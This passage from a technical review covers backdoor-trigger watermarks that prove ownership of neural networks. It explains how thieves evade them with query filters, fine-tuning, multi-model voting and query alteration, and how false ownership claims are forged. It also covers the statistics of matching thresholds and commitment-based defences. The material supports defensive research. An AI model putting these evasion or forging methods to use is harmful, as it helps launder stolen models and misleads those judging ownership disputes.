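Hitaj and Mancini built their filter out of the stolen model. They removed its output layer, so the model output a list of features for each picture, and trained a small network on these features to tell photographs from abstract images. Training took 50 passes over the data at under two seconds each on an ordinary laptop. Filters built this way from five well-known ImageNet networks classified between 93% and 96% of pictures correctly.

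Hitaj and Mancini concluded that the few triggers that got through would not alarm the owner, but this is doubtful for a task with many classes. If the filters' errors fall evenly on triggers and ordinary pictures, about 4 to 7 triggers in 100 get through. With 1,000 classes, an unrelated model that answered at random would match four or more of 100 triggers only about four times in a million. On the same assumption, the filters would also flag 4% to 7% of customers' pictures. They did not report match rates or the effect on the service's accuracy.

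Lee and colleagues tested a thief who has no examples of triggers. He trains one autoencoder for each class on ordinary pictures, so that the "ship" autoencoder redraws ships well and other things badly. When a query arrives, the stolen model classifies it and the autoencoder for that class redraws it. The filter flags the query as a possible trigger if the redrawn picture differs too much from the original. Lee and colleagues set the thresholds so that the filter flagged at most 0.1% of the pictures used to train the autoencoders.

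They tested the filter on equal numbers of triggers and ordinary pictures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. It reached at least 85% accuracy on 38 of their 55 marked models, which they count as vulnerable. But accuracy counts both the triggers it catches and the ordinary pictures it lets through. Doubling the accuracy and subtracting 100 gives the share of triggers flagged minus the share of ordinary pictures flagged. A filter with 85% accuracy that flags no ordinary pictures would therefore catch only 70% of the triggers, which would leave 37 matches out of 100.

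The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The third column gives the value of the formula above for the smallest share of triggers possible at each accuracy. The last column gives the match rate after ordinary fine-tuning, without a filter.

| Triggers | Filter accuracy | Matches left by the filter, at most | Matches left by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures beside the decision boundary | 100% | 10% | 24% |
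| Noise in rarely used activations | 100% | 10% | 8% |
| Noise pattern, one label | 99.64% | 11% | 99% |
| Visible logo or text | 98.62% | 12% | 25% |
| Pictures altered by an encoder | 89.40% | 29% | 20% |
| Relabelled training pictures | 78.00% | 50% | 1% |
| Abstract images, random labels | 67.50% | 69% | 60% |
| Unrelated pictures, one label | 49.73% | 100% | 99% |

A filter can easily find triggers made with added marks or noise, but abstract images are hard to detect, at least on CIFAR-10, whose ordinary pictures vary a great deal. On handwritten digits, where ordinary queries look alike, the same filter scored 99.5% on abstract images and over 98% on unrelated pictures. Out-of-distribution triggers are therefore much easier to spot when the task is narrow.

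The filter flagged more of the customers' ordinary pictures than its threshold suggests. On TinyImageNet it scored only 39.4% against unrelated pictures, which is possible only if it flagged at least 21% of the ordinary ones. Each autoencoder there had about 25 pictures to learn from, and a thief with so little data could not use this filter without losing customers.

*BlockDoor* (Puah, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) assumes a thief who has a third of the training data and knows the watermarking method but not the triggers. It uses a separate filter for each of three kinds of trigger and tests the filters on CIFAR-10.

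| Filter | Match rate | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial triggers | 100% → 12% | 84.87% | 84.75% |
| Out-of-distribution triggers, similar pictures in the filter's training data | 100% → 12% | 85.94% | 79.83% |
| Out-of-distribution triggers, no similar pictures in the filter's training data | 100% → 83% | 85.94% | 77.88% |
| Relabelled ordinary pictures | 100% → 2% | 85.33% | 64.45% |

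One of Puah and colleagues' filters cut the match rate by 98% but lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points. Another cut the match rate by 88 points and lowered accuracy by under 1%. They advertise the better figure from each filter, a cut of up to 98% in the match rate and a loss of under 1% in accuracy.

The filter for adversarial triggers works best. A classifier detects the pattern that the fast gradient sign method leaves, and an autoencoder then redraws the picture without it. If the filter flags a customer's picture by mistake, the customer still gets an answer based on that picture, which probably explains the small loss in accuracy.

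How well the filter catches out-of-distribution triggers depends on what the thief expects. Its training data included pictures from other collections as examples of suspicious queries. When some of these came from CIFAR-100, the source of the triggers, the filter caught about 98% of the triggers, going by the formula. When Puah and colleagues left CIFAR-100 out, it caught about 19%. An owner therefore benefits from keeping secret both the pictures and the kind of picture used. Both versions also lowered accuracy substantially. The better one lost six points, so it must have flagged about 8% of customers' queries.

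To catch relabelled pictures, the thief needs a way to judge what each picture shows without relying on the stolen model. Puah and colleagues did this by partly training a network of their own and fitting a simple classifier to its features. The service's accuracy then fell to 64.45%, or 71.11% when they used a larger collection of similar pictures. A thief's own classifier will probably be worse than the stolen one, because a thief who could build an equally good one would have little reason to steal.

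### Several stolen models at once

A thief who steals several models for the same task can check each model's answers against the others'. Hitaj and Mancini trained seven networks to read handwritten digits, each with its own ten abstract images as triggers, and combined them into one service that returned the most common answer. If no answer was most common, the service picked one of the networks' answers at random. Every network was more than 99% accurate, so they nearly always agreed on real digits. On one owner's triggers, only that owner's network had learned the target label, so the other networks' answers were guesses.

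On average, an owner could confirm at most 25.5% of their triggers when the thief combined seven networks, and 34% when the thief combined three. For ImageNet models, Hitaj and Mancini estimate about 15% with seven networks, because the networks' predictions among 1,000 classes rarely match and the tie-break picks the owner's answer one time in seven.

Even these low shares can expose a copy if there are enough triggers or classes. With ten triggers, 25.5% means two or three matches, which an innocent model could get by luck. With 100 triggers, it would mean about 25 matches, while an innocent model would get about ten by chance. On a task with 1,000 classes, 15 matches out of 100 would be overwhelming evidence of copying.

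Hitaj and Mancini tested the vote only on abstract images. It should work much better against relabelled ordinary pictures, even though these are the hardest triggers to spot in a single query. Suppose a thief has three good models, and the owner of one trained it to call a particular dog a "cat". The other two will recognise a dog and outvote it. The match rate would fall to almost nothing, and customers would get answers at least as accurate as before.

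### Tampering with every query

The thief can also alter every query instead of deciding which ones are suspicious, hoping to destroy the trigger but preserve the content. Namba and Sakuma showed in 2019 that an autoencoder can remove or dilute a logo placed on a picture, a method they call query modification. Blurring, cropping and compression are simpler ways to alter the queries.

These changes harm fragile marks most. In *ROSE*, Kallas and Furon (2022) found that Guo and Potkonjak's signature of altered pixels did not survive JPEG compression. Their own triggers, which are ordinary training pictures with new labels, lost up to 32 percentage points of their match rate to JPEG compression on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was then 6.4 points below the original model's, a noticeable loss for the thief.

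The owner can prepare for this by altering some triggers and ordinary pictures during training. *ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used ten kinds of alteration. On CIFAR-10, the match rate after WebP compression rose from 55.79% to 88.56%, and after blurring from 83.19% to 98.77%.

### Making the triggers blend in

Owners have tried to hide their triggers in several ways, each with a cost of its own.

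Li and Zhang reported that pictures with a logo hidden by their encoder evaded detection. Lee and colleagues attribute that result to a weak test, and their own filter scored between 79% and 95% against these triggers across the five picture collections. The filter probably works because an autoencoder trained on clean pictures fails to reproduce the hidden logo. Ordinary fine-tuning left at most 20% of the matches.

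Another approach builds triggers from the task's own data. In *DeepTracer*, the owner shrinks four pictures from four different classes to a quarter of their size and tiles them into one. Yang and colleagues tested two general-purpose outlier detectors. One compares how crowded a picture's neighbourhood is with the neighbourhoods around it, and the other measures how easily random splits of the data isolate the picture. The detectors caught from 0.01% to 37% of the triggers in marked models, and at least 66% of the matches remained. But neither detector had learned from examples of triggers. A person would immediately notice the four small photographs, and a classifier trained on tiled pictures probably would too. Yang and colleagues did test thieves who knew about the tiling, but those thieves used that knowledge only to retrain the model.

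The *ComMark* triggers are less conspicuous because they are almost indistinguishable from the original pictures. To make one, the owner converts a picture into frequencies, as JPEG does, discards the finest detail and converts it back. Every trigger gets the same target label, so the network learns to associate this compression with that label. After six kinds of model extraction on CIFAR-10, the copied models still gave the target label for 85% to 99% of the triggers.

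Yang and colleagues found that their JPEG-style compression triggered the watermark on over 99% of pictures, while none of the six other alterations they tested did so on more than 19%. But JPEG is the usual format for photographs, so some ordinary customers may send triggers by accident and get the target label. A thief who learns the method can also make as many triggers as he likes.

Namba and Sakuma's disguise is still the most thorough because it uses ordinary, unchanged pictures as triggers. Kallas and Furon adopted it and computed the labels from a secret key. Their watermarked models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy and gave the assigned labels for between 82.5% and 92.5% of the triggers. They did not test the triggers against a filter.

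This disguise makes the picture look ordinary, but the model's wrong answer can still reveal it. Lee and colleagues' filter scored 78% against relabelled pictures on CIFAR-10 and 85.5% on traffic signs, well above guessing. This is probably because the filter uses the stolen model's answer to choose an autoencoder. If the model calls a dog a "cat", the picture goes to the "cat" autoencoder, which redraws it badly.

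Even perfectly disguised pictures can arouse suspicion if they are sent in an unusual pattern. *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025) warns that a thief may recognise a test from its queries and responses. A hundred abstract images from a new account within a minute are an obvious test. With little effort, the judge can spread the triggers over many accounts and several weeks and mix them with ordinary pictures. This hides the batch but does nothing against a filter that examines each picture separately. The filters described above all work that way, so their results cannot show how much spreading would help.

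Spreading also cannot replace triggers that the thief has already recorded. According to the same paper, the owner fixes the number of triggers during training. The paper's remedy is to compute new adversarial examples from the original model for each test, which is a form of fingerprinting. These examples would have to pass the kind of filter that worked best in *BlockDoor*, although *BlockDoor* tested it against only one simple way of making them.

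### Why hidden triggers are easier to overwrite

A trigger that looks like an ordinary picture but has a wrong label conflicts with the model's task. If the trigger shows a dog, a thief who fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled dogs also pushes it towards calling the trigger a dog. Ordinary data doesn't correct the label of an abstract painting in this way. The conflict can also reduce the model's accuracy, as the earlier comparison of schemes showed.

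The results of Lee and colleagues fit this explanation. Across the five collections, relabelled training pictures kept 0% to 6% of their matches after ordinary fine-tuning and at most 2% after extraction. But the conflict does not always hold. On CIFAR-10, the unrelated pictures with one label escaped the filter completely and kept 99% of their matches after fine-tuning. This held only while the thief knew nothing about the method, and on traffic signs the same filter scored 97.91% against them.

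Kallas and Furon found relabelled pictures far more durable in *ROSE*, where fine-tuning removed at most 3.91 percentage points of the match rate. But their learning rate (the size of each training step) was one-fiftieth of the one Lee and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. A thief can use the larger steps as long as the model stays accurate, so Lee and colleagues' test is the better guide to durability.

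Results for extraction also conflict. Kim and colleagues' margin-based triggers, which are also relabelled pictures, did well in the CIFAR-10 copies that Pautov and colleagues made. In the *ComMark* experiments, however, the copies gave the assigned label for only 11% to 14% of these triggers, which is about chance. Those copies were only 29% to 60% accurate, and a copy that has learned the task poorly is unlikely to have learned exceptions to it.

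### Tests of stealth that do not measure the same thing

Researchers now often report how stealthy their triggers are, but their measures cannot be compared. The table shows three measures for CIFAR-10. Structural similarity measures how closely each trigger matches a clean picture, with 1 meaning identical. The third column gives the share of triggers that the outlier detector that compares neighbourhoods flagged, and the last column repeats the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' filter.

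| Triggers | Structural similarity (*ComMark*) | Flagged by outlier detector (*ComMark*) | Filter accuracy (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 0.02 | 0% | 67.50% |
| Noise pattern | 0.61 | 10.27% | 99.64% |
| Visible logo or text | 0.99 | 9.99% | 98.62% |
| Pictures altered by an encoder | 0.996 | 0% | 89.40% |
| Relabelled ordinary pictures | 1 | 9.80% | 78.00% |

Lee and colleagues' filter finds almost all pictures with "TEST" written across them, even though such a picture scores 0.99 for similarity to the original. That similarity matters little to a thief, who has never seen the original and wants to know whether a query looks like what customers send.

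The outlier detector is no better a guide. It flagged 10.22% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and none of the abstract images, so it rated the abstract images as more normal than the ordinary ones. It flagged relabelled pictures at about the same rate as ordinary ones, 9.80%, because only their labels had changed. A detection rate of 0% is therefore weak evidence that triggers are hidden, though Yang and colleagues present it as such. Abstract images also score 0%, yet the filters Hitaj and Mancini trained recognise such images more than nine times out of ten.

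The same detector flagged 0.30% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures in *DeepTracer*, about a thirtieth of the share it flagged in *ComMark*. A detector set to flag fewer customer queries also catches fewer triggers, so the two papers' detection rates cannot be ranked. An owner needs to know the match rate that remains after a filter trained on similar triggers, with the share of wrongly flagged customer queries held fixed.

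Detection also depends on where the thief looks. *Cert-LAS* (2026) tested two watermarks for models that generate pictures from text prompts. The thief could examine the prompt for words that did not fit their context, or check whether removing a suspected trigger changed the pictures. One of the watermarks, SleeperMark, had a detection score of only 2.45% when the thief checked the pictures, but more than 95% when he checked the prompts.

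## How many triggers and matches prove a copy

A thief can lower a stolen model's match rate from 100% to almost any level by fine-tuning the model and filtering its queries, while an independent model will match a few triggers by chance. The judge therefore needs to know how many matches could occur by chance, and usually uses a hypothesis test to find out. The judge provisionally assumes that the suspect model is independent, calculates how often an independent model would match at least as many triggers as the suspect did, and rejects the assumption only if this would almost never happen. The false-alarm rate is the chance that an independent model fails the test.

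### The odds for an innocent model

Suppose an independent model matches each trigger with probability p, and the result on one trigger has no bearing on the others. Any particular sequence of k matches and n − k misses then has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. The number of matches K therefore follows the binomial distribution:

Pr[K = k] = n!/(k!(n − k)!) · p^k (1 − p)^(n−k).

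To find the chance of k or more matches, the judge adds up these terms from k to n. In the running example, n is 100 and p is 0.1.

| Matches out of 100 | Chance that an independent model does at least as well |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
| 16 | 4% |
| 21 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 28 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 46 | 1 in 35 quintillion |

With 100 triggers and ten classes, 16 matches would meet the 5% standard common in science. Watermarking researchers often want a much lower false-alarm rate. Szyller and colleagues aim for a rate below 2⁻⁶⁴, or 1 in 18 quintillion. Tekgul, Xia and colleagues (2020) use the same target in *WAFFLE*, a watermarking scheme for models that many devices train together without sharing their data. For 100 triggers and ten classes, they put the threshold at 47%. Adding up the probabilities directly gives 46 matches, which is close to their figure.

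### How many triggers to make

An owner has to choose the size of the trigger set before training, and for that a formula that can be solved for n is handier than a sum. The derivation is short. For any positive number s, the quantity e^(sK) is at least e^(stn) whenever the match rate reaches t. The chance of reaching t is therefore at most the average of e^(sK) divided by e^(stn). Because the triggers are independent, the average is a product of n equal factors:

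Pr[K ≥ tn] ≤ ((1 − p + p·e^s) / e^(st))^n.

This holds for every s, so one may pick the s that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is the one with e^s = t(1 − p)/(p(1 − t)). The result is

Pr[K ≥ tn] ≤ exp(−n · KL(t‖p)), where KL(t‖p) = t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a coin that lands heads with probability t is from one that does so with probability p. It is never smaller than 2(t − p)², and substituting that gives a cruder bound, Hoeffding's inequality:

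Pr[K ≥ tn] ≤ exp(−2n(t − p)²).

Suppose an unrelated model matches each trigger with probability p = 0.1, and the owner claims a copy when at least 50% of the triggers match. For a false-alarm rate below 2⁻⁶⁴, the exponent in either bound must reach 64 ln 2, or about 44.4. Each trigger adds 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 to the exponent in Hoeffding's bound, so the owner needs 139 triggers. In the sharper bound each trigger adds 0.511, so 87 are enough. The exact sum gives 83. With a 90% threshold, the three trigger counts are 35, 26 and 24.

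With more classes, the judge can allow many more misses. In an example from Szyller and colleagues with 256 classes, a suspect can miss 80% of 70 triggers and the chance of a false accusation still stays below 2⁻⁶⁴, so 14 matches would prove the copy. The next table gives the number of matches needed out of 100 for tasks with different numbers of classes.

| Classes | False-alarm rate below one in a million | Below 2⁻⁶⁴ |
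|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74 | 93 |
| 10 | 28 | 46 |
| 100 | 9 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 12 |

The two-class row also applies to the hidden 0s and 1s of Hu and colleagues' TOPMark. Almost all of that mark must survive if the owner has only 100 triggers and wants to meet the strictest standard.

### A formula with the wrong sign

Adi and colleagues also used Hoeffding's inequality to work out a minimum size for the trigger set. With b for the number of bits of security, C for the number of classes and ε for the share of triggers the judge allows the suspect to miss, their condition is

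|T| > b · ln 2 / (1/C + ε − 1).

For ten classes and ε = 0.1, the denominator is −0.8. With b = 64, the condition becomes |T| > −55, which every trigger set satisfies, even an empty one. The denominator is positive only if ε is above 0.9, and a judge that lenient would rule that a model that guesses is a copy. The preprint by Adi and colleagues has the same formula as the conference paper, so this is not a typesetting error in one version.

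Putting the match rate t = 1 − ε into Hoeffding's inequality gives the correct form:

|T| ≥ b · ln 2 / (2(1 − ε − 1/C)²).

The same numbers give 35 triggers. The printed formula has the wrong sign and also lacks the square and the factor of 2, so correcting the sign alone does not fix it. At a threshold of 30%, the formula with only the sign corrected gives 222 triggers, which is too few, while the sharper bound gives 289. The mistake does not affect their experiments, because 100 triggers are plenty at ε = 0.1, but the printed formula is not reliable for choosing the size of a trigger set.

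### Where the one in ten comes from

All of these figures depend on p. If the owner assigns labels at random, as in the running example, p = 1/C even for a network that classifies every abstract image as "frog". The number of matches for any independent model then follows the binomial distribution exactly, provided that the owner drew each label separately, with every class equally likely, and the suspect's developer never had access to the labels.

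Small departures from drawing labels uniformly from all classes do little harm. Liu and colleagues describe the method of Adi and colleagues as drawing each label from all classes except the true one. The chance of a match can then rise to 1/9 for a model that never gives the omitted class, and the judge needs 48 matches instead of 46.

Unrelated networks match much more often if the owner fits the pictures to the labels, as Li and Zhang's encoder does. The label is random, but the picture now depends on it, so an unrelated network's answer may too. Liu and colleagues trained several independent models, and the highest match rate among them for these triggers was 23% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. If p were 0.1, a model would reach 23 matches out of 100 about once in 8,800 tries and 30 matches once in 41 million, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The encoder's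 changes probably push other classifiers towards the target label too, as adversarial examples do.

When labels follow a fixed rule, such as the correct labels in frontier stitching, nobody can calculate in advance the probability p that an unrelated model will match a trigger. A dishonest claimant can also search for triggers that every model matches. Szyller and colleagues warn that their calculation holds only if the process of proving ownership keeps matches random.

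### When a hundred triggers are only ten trials

The binomial formula also assumes that the triggers are independent trials. A set of 100 handwritten 1s that all carry the label "airplane" breaks this assumption, because a classifier that was not copied may give them all the same label, which makes them in effect a single trial. The chance that it matches all 100 might be as high as one in ten, where the formula gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

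*WAFFLE* has a milder form of the problem. The device owners don't share their data, so the model's owner has no training pictures to turn into triggers. Tekgul and colleagues instead make 100 images of random noise and add one of ten coloured patterns to each, with ten images per pattern and a different class for each pattern. The patterns make the triggers easy to learn, as intended. But an independent network that reacts to the pattern and ignores the noise will give the same answer for all ten images with the same pattern. It then passes the 47% threshold by matching five of the ten patterns. With a one-in-ten chance of matching each, that happens about once in 600 tries, compared with the nominal rate of 1 in 18 quintillion.

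An innocent model would have a one-in-41-million chance of matching at least 30 of 100 independent triggers. If the triggers instead formed ten groups of ten, with each group matching or failing together, that chance would be about 7%.

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for such groups. If the triggers come in groups of m, and the results on two triggers in the same group have correlation ρ, the set carries about as much information as

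n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate triggers. For 100 triggers in a single group, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces them to about nine. The rule concerns the spread of the match rate, and the chance of extreme results may be worse than it implies.

The binomial formula fails when similar images share a label. It still holds if the owner draws a separate random label for each image, even if all 100 images are nearly identical. This is another drawback of the single label that Lee and colleagues recommended for durability. It may be an acceptable one, but an owner who uses a single label has to measure the false-alarm rate on real models.

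### Testing many models

Judges and owners rarely test just one model. If an owner scans N independent models, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most N times the rate for a single test. With a threshold of 28 matches, a scan of a million models has about a 30% chance of producing a false alarm. To bring that chance below one in a million, the owner has to raise the threshold to 37 matches. Only nine extra matches are needed because the chance of a lucky result falls steeply as the threshold rises.

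Keeping several trigger sets multiplies the tests in the same way. DAWN creates a separate set for every customer, so comparing one suspect model with the sets of 10,000 customers takes 10,000 tests. Szyller and colleagues also let the owner register an updated set as a customer sends more queries, and they accept a match with any version. Each version adds another chance of a false match, though a smaller one because the versions overlap.

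The false-alarm rate is also easy to misread as the chance that an accused model is innocent. Suppose that ten of the million models are copies and the owner uses a threshold of 21 matches, which an independent model reaches once in 1,200 tries. The scan flags the ten copies and about 800 innocent models. Nearly 99% of the accused models are innocent, although the test flags fewer than one in a thousand independent models. A judge assessing one accused model should therefore ask how many others the owner tested.

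### Thresholds taken from other models

Many schemes have no reliable p, so researchers set the threshold by measuring models. Liu and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

- **Independent.** The judge trains several independent models, runs the triggers on them and takes the highest match rate as the threshold.
- **Extracted.** The judge makes several copies of the owner's model and takes the lowest match rate among the copies.
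- **Mixed.** The judge averages the match rates of independent models and copies.

They add that the judge should use the same threshold for all claims and must fix it before receiving any. The judge therefore first has to train a model and make a trigger set with the same scheme, as an owner would. The table gives their thresholds for CIFAR-10, with 100 triggers in each set.

| Scheme | Independent | Mixed | Extracted |
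|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images, random labels (Adi and colleagues) | 10.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| EWE (Jia and colleagues) | 1.8% | 32.9% | 64.0% |
| Pictures altered by an encoder (Li and Zhang) | 23.0% | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| DAWN (Szyller and colleagues) | 1.0% | 38.5% | 76.0% |

The independent threshold favours the claimant. For the abstract images it is 10%, which an innocent model exceeds about 42% of the time. Using the highest score from several independent models as the threshold does not help much. If the judge measures m such models, another from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the m + 1, so its chance of scoring highest is at most 1/(m + 1). Ten reference models can therefore guarantee only a 9% false-alarm rate. The threshold of Hu and colleagues, which one of 20 unmarked models may pass, allows a 5% rate, which is reasonable for comparing schemes in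 a laboratory but far too high to justify taking away someone's model.

The extracted threshold favours the suspect because Liu and colleagues made their copies by fine-tuning the owner's network on its answers with a small learning rate, which kept the copies close to the original. A thief who trains a network from scratch will usually get fewer matches and fall below the threshold. In Li and Zhang's scheme, a suspect has to score above a threshold of 100%, which even an exact copy cannot do.

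Liu and colleagues consider the mixed threshold the most sensible for real use. It works well for the abstract images, since an independent model would exceed 29 matches only once in 41 million tries. But the average of two groups doesn't correspond to any particular level of proof. The same method gave thresholds of 23.5% for abstract images on the ImageNet subset and 42.4% on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and the strength of the evidence at those thresholds depends on the number of classes. Where the labels are truly random, it is better for a judge to fix the false-alarm rate and calculate the threshold from it. Reference models are still useful for checking p.

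### When fine-tuning closes the gap

Any threshold has to lie above the scores of innocent models and below those of stolen ones. Szyller and colleagues express this as two limits on the share of triggers that a model can miss and still be judged a copy. That share must be larger than the share a real copy misses and smaller than the share a random guesser misses, which is (C − 1)/C for C classes. (They print the second limit as (1 − m)/m for m classes, which is negative because of a sign error.) Each round of fine-tuning raises the first limit and narrows the gap.

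Suppose each of the 100 triggers in the running example survives fine-tuning independently and with the same probability. The table gives the chance that the judge catches a fine-tuned copy at three of the thresholds above.

| Average match rate of the copy | 16 matches (4% false alarms) | 28 matches (1 in 2.9 million) | 46 matches (1 in 35 quintillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
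| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 40% | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 13% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 70% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 87% | 3% | under 0.01% |

At the strict threshold of 2⁻⁶⁴, a thief only has to get the match rate down to 40% to escape most of the time. The figure of 1 in 35 quintillion also covers only luck. The chance that the owner's labels were not really random, or that someone made a mistake in the test, is surely far higher, so lowering the probability of luck from one in a million to 2⁻⁶⁴ hardly makes the verdict safer. A judge could reasonably accept 28 matches and put the effort into checking how the owner made the set.

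More triggers would also help, but the number needed grows quickly as the match rate falls. If a copy still matches 30% of its triggers, a set of 289 gives the judge about an even chance of proving the case at 2⁻⁶⁴. At 20%, the same chance takes about 1,000 triggers. Hu and colleagues used 250 randomly labelled triggers, and after fine-tuning, their network matched only 16.13% of them, or about 40. An independent model matches that many about once in 500 tries, so the result is suggestive but too weak for a scan of many models, where some would match as many by chance. Reaching 2⁻⁶⁴ at the same match rate would take about 2,470 triggers, or 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

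Sometimes a copy matches fewer triggers than an independent model does, and then no threshold can separate all copies from all independent models, however many triggers the owner adds. When Liu and colleagues applied EWE to the face photographs, the highest match rate among independent models was 3.7%, and the lowest among copies was 2.0%.

### A judge with trained parts

In the schemes described so far, the judge only counts matches. Some recent schemes give the judge a trained network instead, so the false-alarm rate depends on what that network has learned. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a scheme, GuardVLA, for models that turn camera images and written instructions into the movements of a robot arm. Two such models that do a task well move the arm in much the same way, so their ordinary outputs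 are weak evidence of where they came from, and a trigger that made a robot move wrongly could be dangerous.

The owner therefore trains the model on camera images that carry a hidden six-bit message, while the correct movements stay the same. To test a suspect model, the judge replaces its projector, which passes visual information to the language model, with a new one. The judge also replaces the part that outputs movements with a classifier that estimates the probability that the model carries the mark. The suspect's provider must therefore give access to some of the model's internals. The owner trains both new parts to tell three models apart: the marked one, a clean one, and one trained on images with random messages.

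Sun and colleagues tested the judge on three models without the new projector, using only the classifier, which has 289 million adjustable values.

| Judge's trained parts | Marked model | Model with random messages | Clean model from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 99.90% | 0.02% | 98.01% |
| Classifier and projector | 100.00% | 0.13% | 0.01% |

The classifier alone gave an innocent model a 98% probability of carrying the mark. It had perfectly classified the marked model and the random-message model it was trained on, so it must have learned some difference between them unrelated to the message. Sun and colleagues call this severe overfitting and conclude that the judge also needs a trained part that brings out the mark. Replacing the part that first processes the images worked about as well as replacing the projector, but they chose the projector because it has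 far fewer parameters.

Adding the projector fixed this particular case, but the way they set the threshold would not have caught the failure. They collect many scores from the clean and random-message reference models and place the threshold so that only a small share of those scores exceeds it. A standard inequality then limits the error due to having a finite number of scores. With N scores and confidence 1 − β, the extra false-alarm rate is at most

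√(ln(2/β) / 2N).

With 10,000 scores and 95% confidence, this comes to 1.4 percentage points. But all 10,000 scores come from two models, and the inequality covers only new queries that the judge sends to those same two models, not an innocent developer's model. For the classifier alone, both reference models would presumably have scored near zero, so the threshold would have been low and the innocent model would have failed at 98%.

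The finished system did better on outside models. Sun and colleagues report nine results for officially released clean models, across three kinds of robot model and several sets of tasks, and all nine scored under 1%. But even if nine innocent models pass, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. An owner who draws 100 random labels can calculate the false-alarm rate without testing any innocent models, whereas the rate for a trained judge has to be estimated by testing them, and a more precise estimate requires testing more.

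## How false ownership claims are made and prevented

The false-alarm rates above measure luck. They assume that the claimant drew the triggers and labels honestly, so that an innocent model can match them only by chance. A dishonest claimant can do much better by building a trigger set to suit the model he wants. He has three ways of doing so:

- **Ownership piracy.** The claimant steals a model and trains a second trigger set into it, so that the model responds to both the owner's set and his own.
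- **Ambiguity attack.** The claimant leaves the model as it is and collects inputs on which it already gives answers that he can present as target labels.
- **Advance claim.** The claimant prepares a set before the other model exists and designs it to match any model for the same task.

Piracy requires the model's weights, whereas an ambiguity attack requires only queries. An advance claim requires neither.

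### Claims on a model that already exists

The simplest ambiguity attack requires no calculation. *Secure neural network watermarking protocol against forging attack* (Renjie Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who collects some pictures, sends them to the model and records its answers as labels. If he does this with 100 new abstract images on the classifier of the running example, the model will match all 100 of his labels, just as it matches the owner's. His labels even count as wrong, because an abstract image has no correct class.

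The attacker has to work a little harder when a scheme gives every trigger the same label. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the attacker makes almost invisible changes to pictures of apples until the model labels each one "airplane". *Preventing Watermark Forging Attacks in a MLaaS Environment* (Lounici, Njeh and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "watermark forging" for all such attempts to claim a model with fake trigger sets.

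Piracy leaves the judge with a similar problem, because the owner and the rival can both have valid claims. In the experiments described earlier, the owner's set largely survived when a rival trained another set into an ordinary neural network. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, both sets passed the ownership test in every run on ordinary networks, even though the rival's matched far fewer triggers. The judge cannot simply prefer the set with the higher match rate, because a thief can train his own set in more thoroughly. In hyperdimensional classifiers, the rival's set usually scored higher.

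### Commitments and timestamps

A judge can settle such a dispute by finding out which set existed first. The owner therefore needs to prove that he had the triggers on a certain date without showing them to anyone. A commitment scheme does this with two algorithms:

- **Com(x, r) → c.** The owner takes a secret x, such as a trigger image, and a random string r, and computes a short value c.
- **Open(c, x, r) → 1 or 0.** Anyone who later receives x and r can check that they produce c.

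A simple version sets c = H(x ‖ r), where ‖ joins two strings and H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string that looks random. To open the commitment, the owner reveals x and r, and the judge recomputes the hash.

The scheme has to be hiding, meaning that nobody can learn anything about x from c. This requires the random string, because without it anyone could find a committed label by hashing the names of all ten classes and seeing which one gives c. The scheme also has to be binding, meaning that the owner cannot later open c to a different secret. With a hash, he would have to find two inputs with the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a good hash function.

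Adi and colleagues commit to every image and every label separately, so the owner of the running example publishes 200 commitments. They suggest a bulletin board with timestamps, such as a blockchain, where nobody can backdate an entry. If there is a dispute, the judge runs the Verify algorithm as follows:

1. The owner gives the judge the 100 images, the 100 labels and the 200 random strings.
2. The judge checks that every label really is wrong for its image.
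3. The judge opens all 200 commitments and compares them with the published ones.
4. The judge sends the images to the suspect model and counts the matches. If the judge allows 10% misses, at least 90 must match.

Liu and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the claimant makes a single commitment to his identity, model, triggers and labels. The judge checks that the claimant's own model also gives the target labels, and that his commitment is older than the suspect's, if the suspect has one. Including the identity stops a thief from presenting the owner's opened commitment as his own.

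These rules defeat piracy and ambiguity attacks. Both attacks require access to the model, and the owner can publish a commitment before giving anyone access, so the thief's timestamp will always be later. An innocent developer who never published a commitment is less safe, because the judge has no second date to compare. The judge could instead reject any commitment made after the suspect model went into service, if there is reliable evidence of when that was.

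Timestamps have to be made before an ownership dispute begins, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model that had one. Without a timestamp, a claimant can query the finished model, compute inputs that work only on that model, and present them as a set made years ago.

### Asking for a model without a mark

Lee and colleagues think a judge can resolve piracy and ambiguity attacks without relying on dates. The judge asks both parties for a working model that contains no watermark and is about as accurate as the disputed one. The owner can supply the network from before it was marked, but the thief has no such version because he stole the model after marking. Image watermarking has a similar test, in which each claimant must produce the original picture.

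Lee and colleagues respond to the objection that a thief could remove the owner's mark and submit the cleaned model. They argue that such a thief would have deployed the cleaned model from the start, so there would be no dispute. They conclude that researchers should test a thief who removes the owner's mark before adding his own, rather than testing piracy alone.

Renjie Zhu and colleagues make the related argument that the owner can give the judge a network that contains only the owner's mark, while the thief has only networks that contain both marks.

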